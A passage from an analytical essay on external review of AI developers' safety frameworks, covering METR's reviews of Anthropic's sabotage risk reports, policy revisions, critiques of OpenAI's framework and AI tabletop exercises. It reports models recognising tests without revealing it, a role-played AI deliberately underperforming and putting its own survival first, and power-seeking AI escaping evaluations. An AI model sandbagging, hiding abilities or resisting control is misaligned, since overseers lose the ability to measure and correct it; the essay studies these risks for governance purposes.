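Both reviews endorsed Anthropic's assessment of the risk, though Bowman says that the internal team disagreed with some of the framing and METR with some of the details. The reviews were not fully independent of each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the reviewers had worked separately. METR read the draft of the internal review soon after starting its own, and a few METR staff had already commented informally on early drafts of the risk report.

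METR agreed that the risk was low, but for somewhat different reasons. Anthropic relied on Opus 4's limited abilities, its apparent lack of dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and partial monitoring and security. METR had less faith in the evidence about goals, because a model might learn to recognise a test without revealing this in its chain of thought. It based its conclusion mainly on Opus 4's limited abilities and the fact that similar models had caused no such trouble.

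The difference mattered little for Opus 4, but it will matter more for stronger models. Reassurance that comes mostly from what a model can't do disappears as the model improves, even without any sign that the model has become more hostile. Anthropic made much the same point, expecting that models might fairly soon be able to subvert many of its tests. When the report came out, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were already outside its scope, and during the later stages of METR's review both had shown signs of knowing when they were being tested.

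The conclusion was also hard to refute because Anthropic gave no probability, which its team couldn't agree on, and didn't claim to have met any predetermined level of risk. Two people could both call a risk "very low" while one thought it a hundred times larger than the other did. METR asked Anthropic to specify which evidence would have changed the conclusion if it had turned out differently. That would help future reviewers more than another round of objections, because they would know which evidence to check.

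### The rules since February 2026

Anthropic turned the pilot into a regular procedure when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, partly because it no longer wanted to tie its safeguards to promises that competitors hadn't made. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and works towards having outsiders review it publicly, following the rules in Section 3.6.

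External review is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each decide whether a report is significantly redacted. Combining the two conditions makes some sense, since any competent outsider can criticise a report that hides nothing important.

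Reviewers must have experience evaluating dangerous capabilities and understand how such evaluations can mislead. They also need incentives to be candid. The reviewing organisation and the people involved may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people may not have close personal relationships with its staff. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. It may withhold text from them only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights.

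The reviewers address the questions METR worked through in the pilot. They say whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, where they disagree and how Anthropic could reduce the risk further. They also judge the redactions. They may not reveal confidential information, but Anthropic can't otherwise restrict what they publish, including criticism of its conduct during the review.

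Anthropic has since changed several of these rules:

| Subject | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing reviewers | Anthropic consults the board and the Trust | Anthropic consults the board and needs the Trust's approval |
| Reviews on request | No such rule | The Trust can require a review of all or part of a report |
| Dividing the work | No such rule | Several reviewers may each take different sections |
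| Disclosing redactions | Anthropic aims to keep them few | Anthropic also discloses each one and aims to justify it |
| Staff who see the full text | Everyone with regular clearance | At least 200 employees |

The Trust's powers, added in version 3.2 in April 2026, are the most important change because Anthropic's conclusion about a model no longer determines whether a review takes place. Members of the Trust could ask for one because a draft worried them, or because nobody had reviewed the subject for a while. But the review may be private, so the public might never learn of it or its findings.

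Anthropic has changed the threshold that triggers a compulsory review. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Since July 2026, the threshold has been met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if overall progress has doubled or looks set to double for reasons that plausibly include automation. A model doesn't qualify on the second test if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic argues that in this case the trend could well continue instead of accelerating. That is a fair reason, but the definition may delay the compulsory review until AI systems are already doing much of the company's research.

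### The reviews of 2026

Anthropic had promised a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It published its next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, before the new rules came out. Anthropic (2026) judged that this model didn't cross the old research threshold either, but added that ruling that out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

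METR (2026) published its assessment on 12 March, about a month after the report, which was much faster than in the pilot. It had reviewed the text of 11 February and then a revised text it received on 3 March. It published both reviews, with an appendix on the differences, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revised text. If Anthropic made other changes that affected METR's opinion, METR would publish an updated review.

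METR (2026) had access similar to that in the pilot. It received a draft of the stress-testing team's review and five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, and Anthropic's staff answered more than two dozen questions. METR also drew on its own measurements of the length of tasks the model could complete and on early results from evaluations it had not yet released, so its judgement of the model's capabilities didn't depend entirely on Anthropic's tests.

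On 8 May, METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's first Risk Report under the new policy. The section covers the risk of catastrophe from automated research by Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model. METR again issued an original and an updated review, and it expected Anthropic to make the changes anticipated in the updated one. Anthropic seems to have gone beyond its own minimum, since it had not concluded that Opus 4.6 was highly capable. But readers can't judge whether the rest of the report is sound from a review of one section.

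Both reviews led to two published opinions, one on the text before revision and one on the text after. This is better than METR's 2025 approach, in which readers saw only the final review and a count of the objections in an earlier draft. Readers can now compare the two opinions to see what changed during the review. The comparison is only a rough measure of METR's influence, because a company may have planned some of the changes anyway.

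Reviewers should also check whether fixes last. In 2025, METR's questions brought to light grading pressure on chain-of-thought reasoning, and Anthropic said it was moving away from this. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, includes "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot" among its topics, so the pressure had evidently not gone for good. A reviewer who checked only the newest argument would miss this, so someone has to keep a list of earlier findings and ask about each one again.

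### Timing, independence and consequences

Under the current rules, an external review can easily come too late to influence a decision. Anthropic's experts draft the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it and decide on any plans for development or deployment. They consider any outside comments that are already available. The report then goes to the board and the Trust, and the external reviewers may get it up to a week later. Anthropic says it will try to have the full review finished before the board and the Trust look at the report, and may require this later. The executives would still have decided first, except when the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparison with competitors, because the board and the Trust must then approve the report too.

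Anthropic doesn't tie reviews to launches because it wants risk reports to be more thorough than the documents it publishes with each model, and to remain applicable for several months. The pilot took half a year, and a review done in the week before a launch might be worthless. But this means Anthropic can justify releasing a new model with an argument about an older one. It promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, though the rules on external review don't cover that analysis.

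Another problem is whether reviewers are independent of Anthropic. According to Bowman, METR had no financial relationship with Anthropic during the pilot, but the policy doesn't specify who pays for a review. It warns against reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, so an organisation that earned half its income from them might qualify. Evaluators also depend on a company for access to models and internal documents, and the company can decline to invite them back. The Trust's approval gives some protection against Anthropic choosing a friendly reviewer, but Anthropic still proposes the names. Anthropic says that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of work and calls the arrangement an experiment.

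AI companies have given up some control over what reviewers publish. In 2025, under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic checked METR's review before it came out. METR considered this reasonable because it had seen sensitive material, and it reports that Anthropic changed nothing. In 2026, several companies agreed to a pilot industry-wide assessment without the right to approve the text of the resulting report, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR calls this a meaningful improvement but says the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

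External reviewers' findings do not bind Anthropic. Even if METR wrote that a risk was unacceptably high, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could disagree and go ahead. Anthropic wants the reviewers' judgements to matter to the public and its own employees, so the main sanction is embarrassment. This may work well when a respected reviewer says plainly that a company is wrong, but it works less well for a list of significant, non-critical objections, which few people outside the field will read.

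There are good reasons not to give a reviewer a veto. METR's staff could be wrong, and they don't answer for the consequences of a delay. Anthropic could instead commit its executives to answering every significant objection in writing before they approve a report. The board would then know which objections the executives had rejected and why. The policy currently requires only a yearly outside check on whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. Anthropic could pass this check even if its risk reports were badly mistaken.

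### A written case against safety

A more adversarial method comes from the literature on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under this proposal, a second team writes the strongest case that the system is too dangerous, and the decision-maker weighs it against the safety case. Bowman avoids the term "safety case" for the pilot because in other industries it implies rigorous methods and decades of statistics on failures.

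METR went through Anthropic's claims and said how far it agreed with each, so Anthropic's choice of nine pathways shaped the review. A team writing the opposing case could start from a different list and combine objections that look manageable separately. For Opus 4, the team might have argued that training had discouraged the model from writing down bad intentions, so their absence from its chain of thought was weak evidence of good ones. It might have added that the alignment tests were suspect for the same reason, and that nobody had shown how hard the simpler kinds of sabotage would be. METR made all these points and still judged the risk low, probably correctly, but a chief executive who read them as one continuous argument might have asked for better evidence before the next model.

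The opposing case also has drawbacks. It could take months to write, and its writers would need the same access as the people who wrote the risk report. They would have to argue for danger whatever they privately believed, so a busy executive might dismiss the document as a formality. A review like METR's is more useful to someone who wants to know what a well-informed outsider believes. A second document also won't make the person weighing the two cases impartial if they want to launch the model.

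Anthropic could combine the two methods by asking its stress-testing team to write the opposing case and METR to assess both documents. It would first have to restore version 3.0's requirement that "separate internal reviewers" look for weaknesses in each risk report. Version 3.4 only says that Anthropic will solicit internal feedback, which could come from anyone in the company.

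## Outside critics of the frameworks' design

METR read Anthropic's risk reports by invitation and could question the staff who wrote them. Most critics work uninvited and have only a published framework. They can still do much of an adversarial reviewer's work by looking for a case in which staff follow every rule and a disaster happens anyway. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, sorted the criticism up to then into three complaints: the frameworks were too vague, covered too little, and gave outsiders no good way to verify them. Vagueness is the least serious of these on its own, because careful people can apply a vague rule well, but their care doesn't help if the rule permits a dangerous release or never takes effect.

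### A review from 2024

The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, wrote *Scaling AI Safely* (2024) as advice to the US standards agency NIST, soon after Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks. It judged both frameworks against nine criteria, such as clear thresholds, safeguards chosen in advance and regular updates. It drew these criteria partly from the frameworks themselves, so it was partly holding the companies to their own ideals. It thought the frameworks were worth having, but underspecified and not cautious enough.

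One of Anthropic's triggers for stronger safeguards was a model that would "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse". The federation pointed out that nobody had defined a substantial increase, and that developers might exploit the ambiguity because safeguards are expensive. That incentive suggests a company would err toward deciding that a model hadn't met the trigger, though the wording alone doesn't show that the rule would fail.

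The federation also objected that OpenAI could keep a model able to copy itself off the company's computers, as long as safeguards reduced the remaining risk. Once such a model has left, the other safeguards are useless, so OpenAI could have followed its rule and still lost control of the model. However, the rule also covered models that OpenAI only forecast would reach this level, so staff might have had time to strengthen security. The objection holds only if the ability arrives without warning, which nobody could rule out with the evaluations of the time.

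A third objection was to an exception that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The federation warned that Anthropic could invoke this exception whenever it judged someone else reckless, which made its other promises less credible. Anthropic then widened the exception. Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* how the second version of the policy let the company lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection.

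### The charge of unjustified confidence

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), Collman, Rogero and Brewer rejected the whole approach, whereas the federation had wanted better frameworks. They wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for warning that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, but the views are their own. They read the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and xAI to see whether each developer manages the threats it understands, tries to discover more, and allows for those it hasn't discovered. They found some effort on the first and almost nothing on the last.

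Part of Collman and colleagues' method is to insert words that the drafters left out. Anthropic wrote that its current safeguards were appropriate for all its models, and they add "we believe". Google DeepMind wrote of models "reaching" a dangerous level, and they add "assessed as". These additions matter because a model can be dangerous without anyone having found out. OpenAI's 2023 framework let staff investigate an alarming result and overrule it if it was wrong, but gave them no way to detect a reassuring result that was wrong.

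If the tests miss a model that is above a threshold, nothing triggers the extra safeguards. A framework can therefore fail even when everyone follows it, and this argument doesn't depend on MIRI's views about superintelligence. The critics acknowledge that Anthropic partly addressed the problem by requiring its staff to argue that a model was far enough below a threshold. Such a margin protects against small errors but not against a model that hides its abilities.

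Their criticism of Meta is just as serious. Meta considered a threat only if its staff could identify a causal path to catastrophe and simulate a scenario along it. Failing to find a path is some evidence that none exists, but Meta excluded the threat altogether on that basis. Its framework would therefore not have covered an attack that nobody at the company had imagined.

The three critics then compare AI developers with older industries. They argue that to run a nuclear plant legally, an operator must understand the machinery so well, and have so many redundant protections, that the plant can often recover even from several unprecedented failures. Oil companies keep formal records of known risks, each with a plan to reduce it or a manager's signature accepting it, and investigators add missing risks after accidents and near misses. NASA publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic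 failure, along with the level of risk at which it would stop. The critics want AI developers to estimate the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards, how often their tests miss a danger, and how much remaining risk they would accept, and to explain each figure.

A developer could reply that nobody has failure records for AI catastrophes, so its figures would be guesses that look like measurements. Collman and colleagues answer that even a rough guess is useful, because a 20 percent chance of disaster calls for different decisions than a 0.2 percent chance. They are right that a published figure would let outsiders see and object to how much risk a company accepts. But it wouldn't help find missed dangers if the same staff derived it from the same tests. A framework without numbers could still work, but the company hasn't said what would count as success.

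The nuclear comparison is weaker evidence against the frameworks' design than it seems, because no policy can include an understanding of AI that scientists don't have. A developer that applied the nuclear standard literally would have to stop building these models, and the three critics come close to saying so. They may be right, but better drafting couldn't answer an objection to the industry's whole project.

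Some developers later changed the relevant passages, though not necessarily because of this criticism. OpenAI replaced its 2023 framework in April 2025. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised to assess the overall risk from its models and explain whether the benefits justify it. This is close to what the critics wanted, except that the policy doesn't require a number.

### OpenAI's framework, statement by statement

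In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) used affordance theory to examine the new version of OpenAI's framework. The theory began in psychology as a way to describe what an object lets people do, depending on their abilities. The researchers asked what individual statements in the framework do for three decision-makers: the company's leadership, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. A statement can demand, request, encourage, discourage, allow or refuse an action, and only demands and refusals leave no way around them.

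| OpenAI's statement, in short | How Coggins and colleagues classify it |
|---|---|
| Leadership can decide without the advisory group | Allows the chief executive to bypass risk evaluations |
| Leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations | Allows the chief executive to reject them alone |
| The group tries to recommend steps that disrupt as little as possible | Requests undisruptive safety advice |
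| The board may reverse a decision | Requests intervention when required |
| OpenAI removes the risk levels "low" and "medium" | Encourages release of "medium" models without extra safeguards |

Outside critics of one framework found that it didn't demand any evaluation or mitigation, and concluded that it doesn't guarantee any mitigation practice. Part of their reasoning is that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". That reasoning would count against even the strictest policy, which would also be a file. The description is also less true now that developers in California can face fines for breaking their own frameworks.

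The finding about the chief executive is much stronger. OpenAI could reject its advisory group's recommendation and release a dangerous model without breaking the framework, so a law that punishes violations wouldn't help. The framework permits too much here, even if its wording is clear. The best defence of this arrangement is that someone has to make the final decision, that the advisory group could be wrong, and that the board can step in. Coggins and colleagues doubt the board's independence because the chief executive co-leads its safety committee. Their evidence is the 2024 announcement that created the committee, which doesn't show who sat on it a year later. Their better example is the board's failed attempt to hold the chief executive to account in 2023.

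Their reading of "medium" is less convincing. OpenAI said it dropped the level because the company didn't use it in its work under the framework. Any threshold leaves some models below it, and the researchers don't show that this one is too high. They also complain that OpenAI prioritises evaluation in only three of the 24 categories in a catalogue of AI risks from MIT. The other 21 include unfair discrimination, environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems, which a policy on catastrophes needn't cover. The gaps within the weapons category are more worrying. OpenAI planned research but no systematic evaluation for nuclear and radiological weapons, and it planned neither for high-yield explosives.

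OpenAI didn't rewrite the passages in question during the following year.

### What immature measurement can excuse

The Federation of American Scientists also provided the best defence of loose wording. It argued that the science of evaluating AI models is young, so a precise threshold could soon be obsolete, and that staff might tick boxes instead of using their judgement. Anthropic seems to have reached a similar view. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because they might miss new risks or be overly conservative, and instead asked for an argument based on whatever evidence was available.

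This is a good reason for flexibility in how staff measure a capability or build a safeguard, but not for letting a chief executive skip the advisory group or leaving an emergency decision without a deadline. A company could settle both of those issues now, without any scientific progress.

Uncertainty is also a reason to apply safeguards early. In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't tell whether its models had passed the threshold for biological weapons, so it activated the stronger protections. It could do this because the protections cost a reasonable amount. At the next level, the same precaution might have required it to stop developing models.

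### The 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy

When Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety framework in February 2026, it admitted that parts of its original plan had failed. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would be a clear event, and that the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead it faced what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, which gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.

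Anthropic also conceded that it might be unable to build the safeguards for higher levels alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. The company could have defined the next level so that it was easy to reach, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It removed or downgraded several commitments instead, which Williams and Freund list:

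| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment of models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | No general promise to pause |
| Protecting model weights from states | A requirement at a higher level | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Planning ahead | Safeguards for two levels beyond current models | Safeguards for the next level only |
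| A model that can replace an entry-level researcher | Required a written case that risks were acceptable | No longer a threshold |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Removed without explanation |

Anthropic kept the protections already in place. It also began to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals on which it grades itself. By April 2026 it had achieved two of them, launching security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Both are easy to check, but they are little evidence of how much safer its models have become.

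Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was especially concerned about incentives. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed a higher threshold could have forced Anthropic to pause, so the company had a reason not to find it. Karnofsky felt this pressure himself, although he doesn't believe it led to any unreasonable decisions. He thought people work harder towards ambitious goals when they can reach them. The old policy had got many departments to cooperate on filters against jailbreaks, whereas protection from state attackers seemed so remote that it motivated hardly anyone. He also didn't expect a lone pause to work as a warning, because without proof of danger, Anthropic would look alarmist while its rivals carried on.

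Williams and Freund, writing on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to support it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception for competitors, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third because using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that it was adding little to the existing risk. But under the new rules, Anthropic's executives still have a reason to understate the role of competitors in a decision to go ahead, because the board and the Trust must approve a risk report only if comparison with competitors plays a major role in that decision.

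Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They suggest inexpensive promises Anthropic could have made regardless of its competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain capability. They report that some people have lost trust in the company because they had thought its promise to pause was binding. The written policy gave Anthropic a way out from the beginning, but the company had called the policy a public commitment, put the later exception in a footnote, and, according to Williams and Freund, failed to correct the impression that it would pause.

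Outside readers of version 3.0 found two passages unclear, and Anthropic revised them in response within six weeks. It clarified its threshold for automated research and stated that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but its commitments barely changed.

### Could a rehearsal have exposed the problem?

Earlier critics had foreseen much of this. In 2024 the Federation of American Scientists warned that costly safeguards would give developers a reason to exploit unclear thresholds, and that competitors' behaviour could become an excuse. It added that promises by single companies are poor tools against a risk that many companies create together. In 2025 Collman and colleagues noticed that Anthropic had deleted its first policy's promise to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. In hindsight this deletion was the best clue in the text, because a company that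 seriously expects to pause has to be able to pay for it.

However, these critics mostly asked for stricter and broader commitments, and Anthropic says it couldn't keep the strict ones. Karnofsky concludes that companies should promise what they can achieve, while Collman and colleagues would presumably conclude that a company should stop if it can't build the safeguards it considers necessary. They disagree about whether a pause by one company would make the world safer, which can't be settled by reading the policy.

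A tabletop exercise could have exposed the practical problem that a pause in training might have no foreseeable end. In a hypothetical exercise at Anthropic in late 2024, with its chief executive and heads of security and finance taking part, the evaluators report that a model may have crossed one of the higher thresholds, but they can't be sure. The chief executive pauses training anyway. When the head of finance asks how long the pause will last, the head of security replies that protection against state attackers would take years, if one company can build it at all.

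The organisers could have based most of the exercise on the ambiguous tests and the difficulty of stopping state attackers, which were real problems that the company's own experts could have described. They would have had to guess how rivals and governments would react, so the exercise couldn't have shown whether pausing was wise. It would have given the board a choice between saving money for a pause, setting intermediate goals and admitting that the promise was unrealistic. Karnofsky began to argue for a rewrite in February 2025, a year before the public learned of the change. A written record of a failed rehearsal might have made it harder for the board to leave the promise standing for that year.

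### What critics can't learn from the text

The first version of Anthropic's policy required evaluations at least every three months and a safety margin, so that a model wouldn't cross a threshold before the next round of tests. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found several shortfalls. It had completed one round of evaluations three days late. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, staff hadn't designed the tests to establish the required margin. Outside critics couldn't have discovered these shortfalls by reading the policy. Anthropic judged that none of them had made its models meaningfully less safe, which may well be true.

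Readers of the text can also misjudge a change that they do see. In May 2025, the month it activated its stronger protections, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It called this a minor revision. The old goal may have been a mistake, or the company may have realised that it couldn't meet it in time, and readers can't tell which from the text alone.

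Unpublished rules may make a company safer than its framework suggests. For example, OpenAI might internally require its chief executive to justify in writing any rejection of the advisory group's advice, and Coggins and colleagues would have had no way of knowing. They can show that the chief executive is allowed to overrule the group, but not whether this has ever happened. Similarly, the federation inferred from the cost of safeguards that there is pressure to keep models below a threshold, and Karnofsky confirmed this as an insider, but neither account shows whether the pressure ever changed a result. To find out, someone would have to compare the evaluators' first drafts with the assessments that the executives approved.

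## Tabletop exercises with players as AI companies and governments

The evaluators' first drafts, if anyone could see them, would show how a company has made decisions in the past, but little about how it would handle an emergency that nobody has faced yet. To explore such emergencies, researchers and governments have run tabletop exercises in which people play AI companies, ministers and sometimes the AI itself, and react to events and to each other.

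The main examples are the game Intelligence Rising, an exercise by the AI Futures Project, two exercises by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and three that RAND ran for European officials. None of them tested a real developer's safety framework by having the company's decision-makers try to follow it. CISA's exercises came closest because people from real AI companies took part, but they tested a procedure for sharing information with the government. The other organisers explored the setting in which a framework has to work, including rivals, nervous ministers and models that outsiders can't evaluate. That setting matters a good deal because some of the most important clauses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks now depend on what competitors do.

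### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the race to build powerful AI. Shahar Avin started it and, after a seed grant, developed it with researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State. According to *Intelligence Rising*, a page by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, they wanted decision-makers to "stress-test their assumptions" about the gradual development of AI. The game therefore tests players' expectations about the future, which may or may not involve a company's safety policy.

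A game typically has four teams, some playing governments such as China and the United States and others playing companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. With more players, the organisers can add Google or another company. A game takes four to five hours, or about three in an abbreviated version. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the creators, said in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) that his team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten it further, without success. The team also built an online version but finds the board game more instructive.

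The facilitators later drew lessons from 43 games played over four years, totalling almost 200 hours. They found that racing destabilised the simulated world. Players often sought international agreements, but these were hard to make robust, and the interests of companies were hard to reconcile with those of states. Unexpected crises, which work like injects, could change the course of a game dramatically. The facilitators came to see international cooperation as crucial for avoiding a catastrophe.

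The games do not establish that companies drop their safety commitments once a rival catches up. They ran from 2020 to 2024, and for most of that time no real framework existed for a player to keep or break. The facilitators' lessons about commitments mainly concern agreements between teams. A team that breaks an agreement can face retaliation from its partner, whereas a developer that rewrites its own framework mostly has to face its staff and critics.

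The games do bear on one kind of clause, a developer's promise to pause whatever its competitors do. Such a promise assumes that restraint by one company can last. The facilitators' experience suggests that restraint is fragile even when several teams have agreed to it. Anthropic gave similar reasoning in 2026 for dropping its general promise to pause.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments on climate cooperation that offer some support for the same conclusion. In these experiments, players must jointly invest enough to avoid a catastrophe. When they don't know where the catastrophic threshold lies, investment collapses, even among players who understand the danger and would prefer to cooperate, because each expects the others to hold back. AI developers are in a similar position if they disagree about which level of capability is intolerable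 and don't know what their rivals would do on reaching it.

The record of Intelligence Rising consists largely of its facilitators' reflections on four years of running it, organized around three research questions they chose. This is a reasonable use of their experience, and someone who has watched dozens of groups make the same mistake has probably noticed something real. But the facilitators' colleagues also wrote the rules. If the rules reward racing, players will race, and running 43 games instead of ten won't make the evidence for this any stronger.

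### The AI Futures exercise

The AI Futures Project produced AI 2027, a detailed forecast in which AI systems speed up AI research until they are superhuman by the end of 2027. Players in the group's tabletop exercise start from a similar situation and make their own choices, in roles that include the US president, China and the chief executive of a leading AI company. In *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the group said it hoped millions of people would eventually play an online version, with language models taking some of the roles.

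In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes a session with a dozen players. Two played the president and his chief of staff, and one represented everyone who works on AI safety. A facilitator ran 30-minute rounds, each covering a few months, and the AI became more capable at the pace of the forecast. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. It wasn't evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good.

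The dice are a clever design choice because they leave open whether the AI is hostile. In another session, the AI was on humanity's side, but the other players didn't know this. Whenever the Western powers tried to find out what it could do, it announced that it was deliberately underperforming, which horrified them. The AI's player explained afterwards that it had been trying to ensure a smooth transition.

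A developer's evaluators would have the same difficulty with such a model. They could record that it was hiding its abilities, but that wouldn't explain why, and they wouldn't have the capability measurement that most if-then rules depend on. If their framework required them to respond to any unexplained underperformance as if the model had crossed the threshold, they would at least know what to do next.

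One player has described two sessions that differed mainly in which government took the danger seriously. In the first, the United States was more worried and more competent than most people expect, and it led an international agreement to pause. The humans won easily. In the second, China was the worried and competent government, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and influence, and it could offer nothing that a determined American leader wanted. It also had little time, because the game began only about nine months before superintelligence. One of the organisers thought China could have played more aggressively.

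Two details of the second session are more relevant to safety frameworks than its ending:

- The American companies' safety evaluations didn't catch the misaligned AI. They mainly looked for flagrant misbehaviour, while this AI sought power within certain ethical limits and wouldn't have done anything flagrant. The player added that, as far as they knew, good evaluations for power-seeking or persuasion didn't exist in real life either.
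- During a power struggle inside an AI company, it became important who physically controlled the computers and wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it talks to anyone. A decision procedure that names the chief executive is of little help if somebody else is typing those instructions.

Both details are good hypotheses, though neither proves anything about a real company. Someone can check them without another game, for example by looking in a framework for a test of power-seeking, or by asking who has permission to change the system prompt of a model used inside the company. The players also consulted OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, because one of the AI's goals was to follow its specification. The Model Spec isn't a safety framework, but an organiser could just as easily have players consult OpenAI's Preparedness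 Framework, which is one.

These sessions are poorly documented. The *AI 2027* forecast drew on roughly 25 exercises, according to a teaching guide on a personal website. Players in the session with the worried Chinese government agreed to the Chatham House Rule, under which they may use what they heard but not reveal who said it. The rule makes it easier for officials and company staff to speak freely, but it also means that much of what outsiders know comes from blog posts and comment threads, where people are more likely to retell surprising games than dull ones.

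### Writing the story in which the policy works

The AI Futures Project also uses a written method that needs no players. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, it challenges a policy's supporters to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. The supporters keep asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests given what the others are doing. If they can't finish the story without an implausible event, the policy has a problem.

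The group lists six weaknesses that this can reveal. Some of its examples concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do the work of human professionals.

| Weakness | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Applause light | The proposal appeals to a value nobody opposes and contains little else | "Democratic" international development of AGI, with no account of how it would work |
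| Bad analogy | The precedent differs in the respect that matters | Retraining displaced workers, when AI can also do the jobs they retrain for |
| Unexamined consequence | Nobody has asked what follows success | Beating China to AGI, without a plan for using a year's lead |
| Optimistic assumption | Someone ignores their own incentives for no stated reason | A safety treaty whose members never look for a way out |
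| Inconsistency | Two parts of the plan don't fit together | An agreement to pause that comes before the technology to verify it |
| Missing what's important | The policy works but leaves the main danger alone | Legal liability in the middle of a race |

The last example takes place in 2027. The leading American company, OpenBrain, is using a system called Agent-4 internally to speed up its research fiftyfold, but it isn't sure whether Agent-4 is aligned. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it keeps using it, but shutting it down would cripple OpenBrain's research and give up its lead. If Congress had made AI developers strictly liable for harm in 2026, the law might have prevented some risky public releases, but it is hard to continue the scenario in a way that has the law solve OpenBrain's problem.

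A supporter of liability could reply that the story focuses on the wrong danger. If the main danger is criminals misusing a model, there will still be courts afterwards, and the prospect of paying damages may well make the company careful. The AI Futures Project accepts this reply and agrees that liability might be one useful measure among several, but it would then ask how likely the situations are where liability makes a difference. The exercise has at least shifted the argument about liability to the question of which disasters it would prevent.

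The group used this method on its own recommendations. It was writing a story in which the United States and China agree to pause before either has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, when it noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which doesn't exist. It added an earlier scene to the story with a crash programme to develop that technology, and it also changed its current policy priorities.

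The AI Futures Project proposes the method for government policy, but the method also works on a company's framework. If Anthropic were in OpenBrain's position, with version 3.4 of its policy in force, its commitment to delay development when it has a clear lead probably wouldn't apply, because DeepCent is only two months behind. Anthropic could still pause, but whoever writes the story would have to invent a reason for it to do so.

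Version 2 of OpenAI's framework creates a different problem for the story. If the company judged Agent-4 to be at the "critical" level, it would have to halt development. The exception for less careful rivals wouldn't apply, because it takes effect only once a rival has released its system, and DeepCent is using its models internally. The author therefore has to explain why the chief executive would accept the halt when a competitor is eight weeks away and he could have the framework amended. An author who writes only that "OpenAI pauses" has made an optimistic assumption of the kind in the table.

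The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the method has drawbacks and considers anchoring perhaps the biggest. A person who has written one future in great detail can easily imagine it and therefore overrates its likelihood, an effect psychologists call the simulation heuristic. Even the best guess about the future may be unlikely, so a policy should also work in other plausible worlds. The group's remedy is to write many scenarios with different starting points.

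It also warns that authors can skip past a passage they don't understand and still come away more confident than before, because the rest was so concrete. Outside readers can help by pointing out such passages. Readers also can't tell from a story which parts its author is sure of or which details the argument needs, so debates can easily get stuck on the wrong ones.

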